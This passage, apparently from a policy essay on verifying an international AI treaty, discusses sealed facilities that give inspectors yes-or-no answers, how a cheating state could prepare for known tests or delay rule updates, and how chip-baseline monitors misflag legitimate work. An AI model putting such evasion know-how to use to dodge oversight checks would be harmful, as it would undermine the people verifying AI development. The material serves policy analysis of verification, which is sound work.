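This design answers Daley's argument well where it applies. Better AI inside the sealed facility would catch more violations, but the inspectorate would still receive only a yes or no. The facility could also analyse power-sensor recordings this way, so inspectors wouldn't need to keep them. The design doesn't help with what inspectors see during site visits or with the locations of the chips.

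Short answers can also reveal a lot together. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility in a million, so the state needs some control over what the inspectorate asks. But if the state knows all the tests in advance, it can prepare for them. Harack and colleagues suggest letting both sides review the code while keeping some of the tests secret, and checking the hidden parts inside the facility too. Each side would still have to accept some code that its own experts had never read.

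A bare "no" would also be hard to act on. The accused state could call the test faulty, much as Russia called the leaked laboratory database unreliable, and other governments would have no evidence to examine. The inspectorate might have to reveal more before anyone imposed penalties, which would bring back the conflict while the accusation was in dispute.

No existing system does all this. Harack and colleagues think states could have one within a few years if they made a serious effort. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on a workshop in Berkeley, says that the roughly 40 participants mostly agreed on a similar basic design, but that demonstrations were at a very early stage. Cankaya adds that China had practically no researchers working on treaty verification. That matters because Chinese engineers would also have to trust the equipment.

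### Which side adapts faster

An antivirus company can send out a signature for a new virus within hours of receiving a sample, without anyone's permission. Under a treaty, the inspected states would help write any new rules, so a state that was cheating could delay them. Meanwhile, its engineers could change their software in a day and test the result on their own chips.

Arms control has rarely had to adapt quickly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997 because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. They put the cycle of change for AI at 6 to 24 months. Inspection equipment would also take time to change. Harack and colleagues estimate that new devices outside the chips might take as little as several months, while new features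 inside the chips would take years to spread.

Staffing could slow the inspectorate further. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

States could reduce the delay by fixing only the goals in the treaty and letting a technical body update the methods. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. States have tended not to request special inspections of a violator with a powerful ally.

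Some checks need more updating than others. Counting, hashing and random sampling work in much the same way whatever kind of model a site runs. Classifiers need new examples as training methods change, and a passport for chips needs a new baseline whenever a site starts a new kind of work. When Kimpson left one legitimate kind of inference out of the baseline, the monitor flagged all inference of that kind. Rerunning jobs falls in between, because the trusted facility would need a few of each new generation of chips, or software that imitates them exactly.
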